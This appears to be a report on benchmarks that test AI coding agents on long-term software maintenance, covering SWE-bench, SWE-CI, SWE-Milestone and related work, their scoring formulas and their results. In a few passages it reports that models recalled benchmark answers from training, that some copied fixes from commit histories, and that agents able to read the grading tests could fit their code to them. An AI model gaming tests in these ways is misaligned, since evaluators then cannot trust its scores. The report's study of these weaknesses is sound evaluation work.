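# Testing AI agents on long-term software maintenance: dependency changes, deprecations and scheduled outages

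## What single-issue coding tests measure, and what maintenance adds

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers and AI companies use these benchmarks to compare agents, meaning language models that repeatedly read files, run commands, edit code and check the results. In the best-known benchmarks since 2023, the agent generally receives a copy of existing software and a description of one problem, and returns one change. The next task starts from a fresh copy of different software.

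Software that people rely on needs maintenance for years after its first release, often because of outside events, such as a library changing, a company withdrawing an interface or a server going down. Ordinary coding tests cover a single issue, but in 2026 several research groups published tests of parts of this longer job. The most ambitious version would ask an agent to build a system and then keep it working over weeks or months of simulated time, while its libraries change and outages occur on a schedule. No published test appears to combine all of this yet.

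### A snapshot, an issue and a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later tests follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their repositories, meaning their code and its history. Users who find a bug or want a feature describe it in a short post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change, called a pull request, and the people who look after the project, its maintainers, decide whether to merge it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's own tests. After they removed everything that would not install or run properly, 2,294 tasks remained.

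Each task starts from the repository as it was just before the fix. The agent gets that snapshot and the issue text, and it produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. The average issue was 195 words long and the average codebase had 438,000 lines, but the average human fix changed only 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. Much of the work is therefore finding where to make the change.

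Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, then grade the patch. A test is a short piece of code that calls the program and checks the answer. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check that the patch solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch regressions, meaning failures in behaviour that worked before the change. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 further tests that check old behaviour.

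An invented example shows how the two kinds work together. Suppose an online shop's repository contains this function:

```
def shipping_cost(kg):
    if kg <= 0:
        raise ValueError("bad weight")
    return 3.00 + 1.00 * kg
```

The issue reads: "Orders with only a gift card weigh 0 kg, and checkout crashes. They should ship free." There are three hidden tests. The fail-to-pass test checks that a parcel of 0 kg costs nothing. One pass-to-pass test checks that 2 kg costs 5.00, and the other checks that a weight of −1 kg still raises an error. Here is how three possible patches would fare:

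| Patch | 0 kg costs 0 | 2 kg costs 5.00 | −1 kg raises an error | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change `<=` to `<` | fails (costs 3.00) | passes | passes | no |
| Return 0 for any weight of 0 or less | passes | passes | fails | no |
| Return 0 for exactly 0, keep the old check | passes | passes | passes | yes |

The first patch stops the crash but still charges the customer for posting nothing. The second makes the change requested in the issue but also removes a safeguard. Neither earns partial credit, because a task usually counts as resolved only if every hidden test of both kinds passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved, so an agent that resolves 485 of 500 tasks has a resolve rate of 97%.

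Each task's environment stays fixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs each *SWE-bench Verified* task in a container with no network access and with outside libraries installed to a fixed specification. It also deletes the project history after the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

### Where the scores stand

In 2023, Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. The version most people quote today is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after three software engineers reviewed each candidate. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, with 97.00%. Its attempts took under ten minutes and cost $1.29 on average. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores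 have saturated.

Those tasks were small. According to Vals AI's breakdown, 455 of the 500 take less than an hour, and only three take more than four hours. Scores also depend on the harness, the program that gives the model tools and runs the loop. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a bare harness with a single command-line tool and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

Flawed tasks are also a reason to distrust the last few points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Engineers judged that 59.4% of them had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a sound fix that uses any other name fails. The audit also found that models had seen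 some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human fix for one task from a snippet of the task description.

The auditors judged about 82 tasks to be flawed and nearly unpassable, but Claude Opus 5 missed only 15 tasks in total. Unless someone has since repaired the tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes may come from skilled guessing about what a test checks for, but some probably come from recall.

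*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was meant to fix this. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of them private code bought from startups, and leaves out trivial edits. The average reference fix changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The grading rule is the same as above, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page states it as two strict conditions, that a fix resolves the issue and that it causes no regressions. When the benchmark came out in September 2025, the highest score was GPT-5's 23.3%. That score is now out of date, and it partly depended on budget. GPT-5 at its high-effort setting resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with spending capped at $2 per task, and 41.8% under the settings used for the paper's main results.

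The highest reported score depends on the source. Morph, a software vendor, lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 among scores that model makers report themselves. On the public leaderboard that Scale runs under standardized conditions, the top score is 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. The lists differ in models and harnesses, and Scale's omits several of the strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agents can therefore score at least 61.5%, and probably well above that.

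OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and OpenAI therefore withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Overly strict tests reject good patches, and tests with low coverage accept incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

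Agents still fail at some single changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 new change requests that practising engineers wrote for large codebases. The median reference solution is 471 lines, and partial work earns partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full marks on all five of its runs. These tasks are harder, but they are still single-issue tests, since each starts from a pinned commit, a frozen state of the repository, and ends with one change.

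### What lands on a maintainer's desk

The shop in the example would need work even if no customer filed another issue. Five terms describe most of the reasons, and they appear in all the maintenance tests.

A dependency is outside code, usually a published library, that a project needs in order to run. The shop would install libraries for taking card payments and drawing charts rather than write its own code. Each library would bring its own dependencies, so even a modest project can depend on hundreds of packages written by people its maintainers have never met. The shop has to deal with the bugs and security holes in all of them.

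A version bump moves the project from one version of a dependency to a newer one. Many bumps are harmless, but some contain a breaking change, which makes code written for the old version fail or, worse, run and give a different answer. Maintainers can't put off a bump forever, because library authors eventually stop releasing security fixes for old versions. If the shop used 40 libraries directly and each published six releases a year, somebody would have to look at 240 releases a year, or between four and five a week, on top of any new work.

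A deprecation is an announcement that an interface (an agreed way for one program to call another) still works but will be removed. If the payment company announces in October that it will close the old version of its interface on March 1, the shop's code will work through February and fail on March 1, even though nobody has changed it. Deprecations are easy to ignore because a warning in a log breaks nothing, so the work tends to pile up near the deadline.

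Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of running all of a project's tests automatically on every change. Maintainers notice most of the problems above through CI, but it also creates work. A test failure may come from the change under review, from a library that published a new release overnight, or from a test that fails at random one time in fifty, and a person has to find out which before merging the change.

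An incident is a failure in a running service that affects its users, such as an outage. The engineer on duty restores the service, perhaps by undoing the last release, before looking for the cause in logs and measurements. Nobody gives the engineer a clear description of the problem, and the first sign is often a measurement getting worse on a chart. A shop that takes payments at night should expect incidents, but a small library that other people install may never have one.

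Outside events set the timing of these tasks. A maintainer can decline a feature request but has to respond when an interface is being shut down or a database stops working, which is why this kind of work takes up so much of the job on any project old enough to have users.

### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

Benchmark authors often call their tasks "long-horizon", but they mean different things by it. Deng and colleagues use the term for SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks might take a professional hours to days, so they are describing human effort. Others mean how long the agent itself runs. For the tests in this report, a third meaning matters most, which is how much calendar time passes inside the test.

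MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI built with the evaluation group METR, illustrates how large the gap between human effort and running time can be. The agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. According to Epoch AI, it can run the original as often as it likes and read the documentation, but it cannot see the source code. Its version must print exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of test cases. On average, 34% of these cases are hidden, because otherwise an agent could pass by storing a table of answers.

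One program that agents had to rebuild was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page estimates that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, although the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and a solve requires all of them. The failed test covered a niche command for date annotations. The models may have seen the original code in training, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that this helped, but agents also rebuilt programs for which there was no sign of memorization.

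Another run, on one of the largest programs, went on for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that no model had fully rebuilt any of the large programs when the benchmark was released. Running time is a poor guide to success or to human effort. The gotree job was weeks of human work but ran for less than a day. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks with long running times. Agents use an average of 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, and frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, more than 1,000 agents worked together for eight days on a prototype operating system in a company demonstration.

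The target program did not change during either MirrorCode run, even over 19 days. The agent had no internet access and could not use third-party libraries, so no dependency could change either. This design is sensible for testing whether an agent can build software, but it means that the agent won't encounter the events that maintainers routinely handle, however long it runs.

The remaining sense is a simulated calendar. The test controls a clock, so weeks of simulated time can pass in hours of real time. An agent might work for ten minutes on a simulated Monday, do nothing until Thursday of the following week, and then face an outage caused by Monday's change. The total effort could be small. The task is difficult because events fall on particular dates and consequences turn up later, and neither token counts nor human hours measure this difficulty.

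### What a single-issue test leaves out

The SWE-bench method leaves out four parts of a maintainer's job, one of which is living with your own earlier code. Every SWE-bench task starts from code that human developers wrote, so an agent never has to work with its own earlier changes. In the shipping example, an agent could add a special case for gift cards, then another for samples, then another for returns, and pass each task. By the twentieth special case, the function would be so tangled that a person would struggle to change the basic rate. Grading one patch at a time doesn't measure this buildup. SWE-CI, which replays months of a project's history, is one of the tests that make the agent build on its own changes.

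Single-issue tests also leave out changes in the outside world. The sealed container keeps scores from different months comparable and prevents an agent from looking up the answer online. But it also removes version bumps, breaking changes and deprecations from the test, so an agent can score 97% on SWE-bench Verified without having to upgrade a library.

Maintenance also involves keeping a service running. Hidden tests start the code, check some answers and stop, so there are no users, no stored data that a bad release could damage and no traffic that keeps arriving while the agent works. The agent also gets a written account of what is wrong, which helps a lot. When Deng and colleagues removed the extra requirements and interface details that come with each SWE-Bench Pro task, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, though part of the drop came from tests that then rejected valid solutions.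 An engineer facing an outage starts with even less information than a problem statement without those details. SRE-Marathon tests this part of maintenance by sending outages to an agent on a schedule.

Finally, SWE-bench tasks have no dates, so an agent cannot be early or late, or act on a warning before a deadline. It also cannot postpone a risky upgrade until after a busy weekend, as a sensible maintainer might. The benchmark grades each patch once, on submission, so a payment fix that relies on the interface that closes on March 1 gets the same mark as one that would work for years.

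## SWE-CI: replaying months of a project's history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on old versions of real Python projects. The agent has to bring each project up to a version that its developers reached months later. It works in rounds, and each round starts from the code it left in the previous one, including any mistakes.

Chen and colleagues, at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, start from the "laws of software evolution" proposed by Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how large programs change. One law holds that a program in use must keep changing or become less and less useful. Another holds that a program grows more complex as it changes, unless somebody works to reduce the complexity. Chen and colleagues take from Lehman that quality degrades as maintenance goes on, and they cite an estimate that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's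 lifetime cost.

They conclude that a test of maintainability needs many changes in a row. A brittle fix, like the special cases piling up in the shop's shipping function, causes trouble only when someone has to change the code again.

### Two commits from one project

Each SWE-CI task uses an older commit (the base) and a newer commit (the target) from the same project. Agents start with the base code and must change it until it passes the developers' tests from the target commit. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 projects, and the two commits are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

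To find these pairs, the researchers searched GitHub for Python projects with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks), a permissive licence, unit tests and files that list the project's dependencies. They found 4,923. They cut the histories into spans and kept 8,311 whose two ends differed by at least 1,000 lines. For each span they built a container and checked that the target code's tests ran in it, which left 1,458. They then ran the same tests on the base code and dropped a span if the tests would not start or if the target passed fewer than five more tests than the base. Of the 137 that remained, they took the 100 with the longest histories.

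The filtering probably favours projects that changed gently, because it excluded any pair in which developers had reorganised the code so much that the later tests could not start on the older version.

The agents can then take any route from the starting commit to the target, without having to reproduce the 71 commits in between. The test doesn't simulate calendar time either. Skylenage's *SWE-CI*, the page where the researchers publish the data, clarifies that the 233 days are the span of the source history, not the running time of the experiment.

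### One round of the loop

Two agents share the work, and by default the same model plays both. The Architect decides what needs doing and the Programmer edits the code. A round goes like this:

1. The benchmark's software runs the target's tests on the current code and saves a full report on every test that should pass but doesn't.
2. The Architect reads the reports, the tests and the source code, works out why the tests fail, and writes a requirements document with one to five items. Each item gives a place in the code, the current problem, the behaviour expected and a way to check it. The Architect must leave the details of the implementation to the Programmer.
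3. The Programmer reads the document, plans the work and edits the code.
4. The software runs the tests again on the edited code, and the next round begins from there.

The loop ends when all the tests pass or after 20 rounds. The requirements differ between agents because they depend on what is still wrong with each agent's code, whereas SWE-bench gives every agent the same issue text.

Suppose the online shop from the previous section passes 60 tests at the base, and the target passes those and 12 more for a new feature that charges shipping by country. In round one the Architect sees 12 failures and writes a requirement that `shipping_cost` take the country into account. The Programmer adds `country` as a required argument. Ten of the 12 tests now pass, but the code that prints return labels still calls the function without a country, so three old tests break. In round two the Architect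 has five failing tests, two that have never passed and three that the Programmer broke.

The instructions also include two restrictions that affect the results. Neither agent may change the tests, which is a sensible precaution, and neither may run them. The Programmer therefore can't test its edits, and learns about a broken test only from the Architect's next document.

### EvoScore

The scoring starts with a count. Let n(c) be the number of the target's tests that some version of the code, c, passes. The base code is c0 and the target code is c*. Chen and colleagues turn the count into a "normalized change", a(c):

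```
a(c) = (n(c) − n(c0)) / (n(c*) − n(c0))    if n(c) ≥ n(c0)
a(c) = (n(c) − n(c0)) / n(c0)              if n(c) < n(c0)
```

The value a(c) is 0 for code that passes as many tests as the base, 1 for code that passes as many as the target, and −1 for code that passes none. In the shop, n(c0) is 60 and n(c*) is 72. After round one the code passes 60 + 10 − 3 = 67 tests, so a(c) is 7/12, or 0.58.

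EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over all the rounds, where N is the number of rounds and c1 to cN are the versions of the code at the end of each:

```
EvoScore = (γ·a(c1) + γ²·a(c2) + … + γᴺ·a(cN)) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)
```

The number γ (gamma) sets how much more later rounds count than earlier ones. At γ = 1 every round counts equally, and at γ = 2 each round counts twice as much as the one before. Chen and colleagues ask for a γ of at least 1 because they consider code maintainable if it stays easy to change. They take this from ISO/IEC 25010, an international software quality standard that defines maintainability by how effectively people can modify software without introducing defects.

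The table shows two invented agents working on a project with 100 passing tests at the base and 140 at the target. The example uses only five rounds to keep the table short.

| Round | Weight at γ = 2 | Agent A: tests passed | Agent A: a(c) | Agent B: tests passed | Agent B: a(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 130 | 0.75 | 104 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 136 | 0.90 | 112 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 0.70 | 120 | 0.50 |
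| 4 | 16 | 116 | 0.40 | 128 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 32 | 92 | −0.08 | 136 | 0.90 |

The choice of γ can decide how agents rank. Agent A nearly finishes in two rounds and then breaks things faster than it fixes them. Agent B gains eight tests or fewer per round, and its number of passing tests never falls. At γ = 1, A wins 0.53 to 0.50, even though its final code is worse than the code it started with. At γ = 2, B wins 0.73 to 0.23, and the last round makes up just over half of the score.

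When Chen and colleagues varied γ, including values below 1, the rankings of real models changed. MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models did relatively better with more weight on late rounds, while Kimi and GLM models did better with more weight on early ones. Claude, Qwen and Doubao models held roughly steady. The researchers guess that these patterns reflect differences in the companies' training strategies, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

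The formula can also hide broken tests, because it uses the net number of passing tests. The shop's Programmer, who fixed ten tests and broke three, gets the same 0.58 as one who fixed seven and broke none. Under SWE-bench's rules, a patch that broke three old tests would score zero. The penalty for a broken test also depends on the baseline. In the table, Agent A loses 0.025 for each broken test above the baseline of 100 and 0.01 for each one below it.

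### Which models break working code

A second measure, the zero-regression rate, covers part of that blind spot. It is the share of tasks that an agent gets through without a regression in any round. A regression counts even if the agent fixes it later, and according to a caution on Skylenage's page, a model may have recovered a round or two afterwards.

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models from eight companies, using more than 10 billion tokens. If each model tried each task once, they used at least 5.6 million tokens per attempt, about a fifth of the average in SWE-Marathon. Most models had a zero-regression rate below 25%, and only two, both from the Claude Opus series, got above 50%. *Dette technique*, an article on the French business and technology site Journal du Net, gives figures for individual models, but its EvoScores are estimates.

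| Model | Zero-regression rate | EvoScore (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.85–0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 0.60–0.65 |
| GLM-5 | 37% | 0.60–0.65 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 0.45–0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | mid-table |

GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made about the same progress toward the target, but GLM-5 broke something along the way in 63% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 in 49%. The comparison did not include Google's Gemini models.

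The low rates make agents look more error-prone than they are, because a single regression in any of up to 20 rounds is enough to fail a task. If every task ran the full 20 rounds with the same risk in each, a zero-regression rate of 25% would mean that an agent broke something in 6.7% of rounds, and Opus 4.6's 76% would mean 1.4%. The ban on running tests probably also increases regressions. In ordinary use, a coding agent runs the tests before it hands over its work, and a real project's CI system would normally stop a change that broke them. SWE-CI carries the broken code into the next round. However, an agent that changed nothing would score 100%, so the rate means little without the EvoScore.

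These results date from spring 2026, and the models in them are now old. Within each company's range the newer model always had the higher EvoScore, so current models would probably do better. The benchmark has since grown from the full set of 137 tasks described on Skylenage's page to 226 in a later release. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used that release and drew on published runs by GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, as well as Claude Opus 4.6. It includes no runs by Claude Opus 5, any Fable model or GPT-6, and does not report EvoScores or zero-regression rates for the models it covers.

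From SWE-CI runs on 108 tasks, Jiang and colleagues collected 453 versions of the code in which an agent's edits had broken tests that passed at the start. Of these, 28 came from GPT-5.5 and 97 from Kimi-K2.6. The researchers kept only regressions that the same agent later repaired, so these counts are not failure rates.

Two of the paper's examples show what can go wrong. In poethepoet, a tool for running a project's routine commands, an agent deleted code that added line breaks at the end of the help text, which caused eight previously passing tests to fail. In pydantic-xml, which converts XML data into Python objects, an agent added a call that marks a piece of the input as processed. The call also empties that piece, and the agent put it before the line that reads the contents. Both were small mistakes within larger changes, and running the tests once would have exposed either of them.

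Repair is also unreliable. Jiang and colleagues asked other models to fix 150 of the broken versions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6-Luna got all the broken tests passing again in 70.7% of its attempts, but it broke some other test in 34.0%. Only half of its attempts fixed the failures without breaking anything else.

### A target that never moves

SWE-bench hides its grading tests, but both agents in SWE-CI can read them. This removes one source of unfairness, since no agent has to guess a function name, such as `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. However, an agent can also write code to fit the answers in the tests.

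The set of tests never grows, either. A special case that satisfies a test in round two will still satisfy it in round 20, and it does harm only if it interferes with another test. This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument for their design, which is meant to expose brittle code over successive rounds. In a real project, new requirements would expose it, because customers later ask for things that the special case doesn't cover. In SWE-CI, the Architect can see all the failing tests from the first round, and the limit of five requirements per round only spreads them out, so the work is closer to clearing a backlog than to keeping up with a changing project.

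Because the target is fixed, the best agents also do the least maintenance. An agent that passes every test after round one gets an EvoScore of 1 and stops, so it never has to build on its own code. As models improve, more of the tasks will become something like a large single-issue test. SWE-Milestone instead cuts a project's history into milestones that depend on earlier ones. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of package upgrades, raises another objection, that the endpoints do not match official releases, which maintainers bundle, document and test for their users.

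Because the requirements come from failing tests, the benchmark also leaves out anything without a test. An agent could make a program ten times slower or leave its documentation badly out of date without losing points if no test checks for it. The score also combines the Architect's and Programmer's skills, so a poor result may come from an Architect that misread a failure or a Programmer that made a bad edit.

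SWE-CI's instructions make it even harder to reward good design. Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, complexity grows unless somebody works to reduce it. That work usually means tidying code without adding features, such as merging three nearly identical functions into one. SWE-CI instructs its Programmer to make only the changes that the requirements call for, and its Architect to prioritize whatever makes the most tests pass. An agent that followed these instructions closely would do little tidying, so if its progress slowed in later rounds, the instructions would be part of the cause.

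The same priority rule makes late rounds harder for another reason. The Architect first picks the changes that fix many tests, which leaves the stubborn failures for the end, so even an agent that wrote flawless code would slow down. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that in tests of this kind, the result of a later task reflects both the task's difficulty and the code it starts from. EvoScore can't separate the two, so determining whether the agent's own code causes the trouble requires a comparison with developers' code on the same task.

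SWE-CI also deliberately leaves out library changes. Chen and colleagues split each project's history wherever its dependencies changed, so that they stayed the same within each span. They then built one container from the target's configuration and used it for every round. An agent therefore never has to move to a new version of a library, and no library change can break its code.

This keeps the tasks repeatable, as in SWE-bench, but makes the sample unusual, since a project that goes 233 days without changing its list of dependencies is either very stable or somewhat neglected. Every task begins just after the developers changed a dependency and ends just before they changed the next one, except where the start or end of the project's recorded history sets the boundary.

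## SWE-Milestone and Multi-step SWE: dependent tasks on the agent's own code

SWE-CI shows its Architect every failing test from the first round, so the target never changes. SWE-Milestone hides the tests and hands out written requirements a few at a time, and many of them build on code that the agent wrote for an earlier one. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClaw*, introduced the benchmark under that name and later renamed it. (Gangda Deng, the first author, is not the Deng who led SWE-Bench Pro.)

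### From a commit log to a graph of milestones

Deng and colleagues use milestones as tasks, which are groups of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. They argue that single commits make poor tasks because many are trivial, such as typo fixes, and a few are huge. A project's log also lists commits in the order developers merged them, which can make unrelated commits look connected. Whole releases are too coarse because one release can bundle hundreds of commits and hide which changes depended on which.

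A pipeline named DeepCommit finds the milestones, mostly with agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and some human guidance:

1. It takes the commits on a project's main branch between two releases and drops those that touch only documentation, configuration or build files. For each remaining commit, it looks up which earlier commits last changed the same lines. If commit B edits lines that commit A wrote, B depends on A.
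2. An agent picks seed commits, usually fewer than 20, that each open a new theme. Other agents gather related commits around each seed, going by shared files, dates and linked issues. A coordinating agent makes sure that every commit ends up in exactly one milestone.
3. The pipeline links two milestones when one needs the other's code. Most links follow from the line-by-line record, and agents add less obvious ones, such as a function that calls another in a different file. Agents also split oversized milestones and merge tiny ones.
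4. The pipeline rebuilds the project by applying the commits in an order that respects the links. When a commit won't apply, an agent repairs the graph, usually by adding a missing link. The pipeline then builds a container for each milestone, runs the tests three times and discards any whose results vary.

The result is a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks with one-way links that never form a loop. In the shop, "print customs forms" and "show delivery prices in the basket" might both depend on "charge shipping by country" but not on each other.

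The benchmark has 98 graded milestones with 109 links between them. They come from seven projects in five languages, including scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, and Dubbo, a Java framework for connecting services. The average human change is 570 lines in 27.4 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench. For each milestone, the agent reads a requirements document that averages about 1,350 words. An agent drafted these documents from the developers' changes, and 71% of them were then revised in a review led by human experts, mostly to remove hints about the solution or the tests.

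DeepCommit leaves out a good deal of ordinary maintenance. Deng and colleagues compared its graph for one scikit-learn release with a human annotator's. The annotator sorted 373 commits into milestones, but the pipeline kept only 201 of them. Its filters removed 73% of the commits that modernised the build system and 39% of the small independent bug fixes. The benchmark therefore tests connected feature work more than miscellaneous tasks, which are a large part of a maintainer's work.

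The agent works in one long session. It reads a queue of open milestones, implements one and submits it by tagging the commit. The tag is final, and it unlocks any others that depend on that milestone, even if the work is faulty. The agent can still fix an earlier mistake while working on a later milestone, but it has to find the mistake itself.

### A score for new and old behaviour

SWE-CI's formula subtracts broken tests from fixed ones. SWE-Milestone keeps the two counts apart and combines them only at the end:

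```
recall    = fixed / required
precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)
score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Here "required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests for the milestone, "fixed" is the number of those the agent's code passes, and "broken" is the number of pass-to-pass tests it fails. The added 1s keep precision defined when the agent changes nothing. The last line is a harmonic mean, like the F1 score, so it is low if either value is low.

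The table applies this to the shop's country-shipping work, with 12 new tests and 60 old ones, and gives SWE-CI's normalized change for comparison.

| The agent's code | Recall | Precision | Score | SWE-CI's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 10 new tests, breaks 3 old ones | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Passes 7 new tests, breaks none | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Passes all 12 new tests, breaks 40 old ones | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

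SWE-Milestone's score distinguishes the first two agents but ranks the one that broke three tests higher. A separate resolve rate counts only milestones on which every test of both kinds passes, so none of these three would qualify.

In the real projects, the average milestone has 17.1 tests of new behaviour and 6,218 of old behaviour, so one careless edit to shared code can outweigh everything else the agent got right. Scikit-learn raises the first average, with 97.2 new-behaviour tests per milestone, while the other six projects average between 1.1 and 7.6.

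### Above 80% alone, 38% in sequence

Deng and colleagues tested 12 models in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with any company's models. They also ran some of the models on isolated milestones, where the agent started from the developers' code each time. Frontier models scored above 80% on these, but the best score was 38.03% when agents worked through the milestones in sequence.

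| Model and harness | Score | Recall | Precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.03% | 55.21% | 37.33% | 8.46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.29% | 56.32% | 37.84% | 11.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.58% | 47.63% | 29.62% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 28.88% | 49.70% | 27.81% | 9.58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.25% | 32.70% | 25.46% | 13.37% |
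| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 13.46% | 26.65% | 12.65% | 4.78% |

Even Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best resolve rate at 13.37%, left at least one test failing in about seven in eight milestones. Agents mostly resolved early milestones with few prerequisites. Scores fell most on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% on milestones in sequence.

The score on isolated milestones is high partly by design. While checking the requirements, the reviewers had a strong agent attempt each milestone on its own and added whatever information it had lacked, until the best models reached 80% to 90%. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because it rules out impossible tasks as the cause of the low scores. But the sequential agent also carries a long conversation that the harness periodically compresses, so the gap of about 40 points reflects both its earlier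 code and the long conversation. SWE-Maintain's paired comparison of agent history and developer history isolates the effect of the code better.

The scores are also old, since the newest models in the paper, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are from early 2026. In Claude Code, the score rose from 25.85% with Opus 4.5 to 36.29% with Opus 4.6, so current models would probably score much higher than 38%.

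### How one unfixed error spreads

One error that Deng and colleagues examined comes from Dubbo, which passes each request parameter along a series of components until one accepts it. The milestone required the agent to stop the last component from decoding data stream parameters. The developers put the check in the method that works out the value, so the component still accepted the parameter and Dubbo filled in the stream afterwards. The agent put the same check in the method that determines whether the component accepts the parameter, so no component accepted it and three old tests failed.

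To see what such an error does later, the researchers followed each test that went from passing to failing until the agent repaired it or the run ended. They call the resulting record an error chain. An invented version for the shop shows the main kinds of event:

| Milestone | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charge shipping by country | All 12 new tests pass, but the agent forgets the return-label code and three label tests crash (the root cause) | 0.90 |
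| 2. Print customs forms with return labels | The new code calls the label code, so both new tests crash too (an inherited failure) | 0 |
| 3. Add discount codes | All four new tests pass, but the five earlier failures remain | 0.67 |
| 4. Prepare a sample label at startup | The program crashes as it loads, so no test can run (missing results) | 0 |

The agent made one mistake in milestone 1, and its work on discount codes was perfect. Its score of 0.67 for that work depends on counting the tests from milestones 1 and 2 as old behaviour. The definitions suggest this, because the developers' code determines which tests should already pass. If so, a feature that never worked lowers precision at every later milestone, just as a feature that the agent broke would.

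In the real runs, inherited failures and missing results made up a growing share of events as projects went on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the errors of Opus 4.6 and traced about 57% of the events in these error chains to faulty logic. It attributed the rest to omissions and unnecessary changes. Agents repaired some errors, but new ones accumulated faster.

Recall and precision also diverged, with the total new behaviour that agents delivered growing almost linearly while precision levelled off for every model. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still write new features late in a project but can't stop regressions from accumulating. In a guest post that shares the paper's title, *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen put the eventual ceiling for Opus 4.6 at about 45%. This is a rough estimate because it extrapolates a fitted curve beyond projects of 9 to 23 milestones. The scoring rule may also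 explain part of the levelling off, if it penalises the same unfixed error repeatedly.

### The compounding arithmetic

Suppose each of ten steps has an 80% chance of being fully correct and no step affects another. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. At 95% per step it rises to 60%, and an agent would need 97.8% on every step to get through all ten 80% of the time. This is why a score that looks good on single tasks can mean very little for a long job. (The 80% in this example is a chance of complete success, so it isn't the same thing as SWE-Milestone's isolated score, which includes partial credit.)

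Real steps are not independent, though. An error stays in the code and makes the next step more likely to fail. Some projects are also harder than others, so an agent that has failed one step is probably working on a hard project and will fail more. Both effects concentrate failures in the same runs, so more runs have no failures than the simple calculation predicts.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) measured this bunching in a benchmark of long chains of steps. Steps passed 70.2% of the time when the previous step had passed, and 14.1% when it had failed. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps. If the steps were independent, it would complete about 1.1% of eight-step chains, the median length, and 5.9% of five-step chains, the shortest. It actually completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts.

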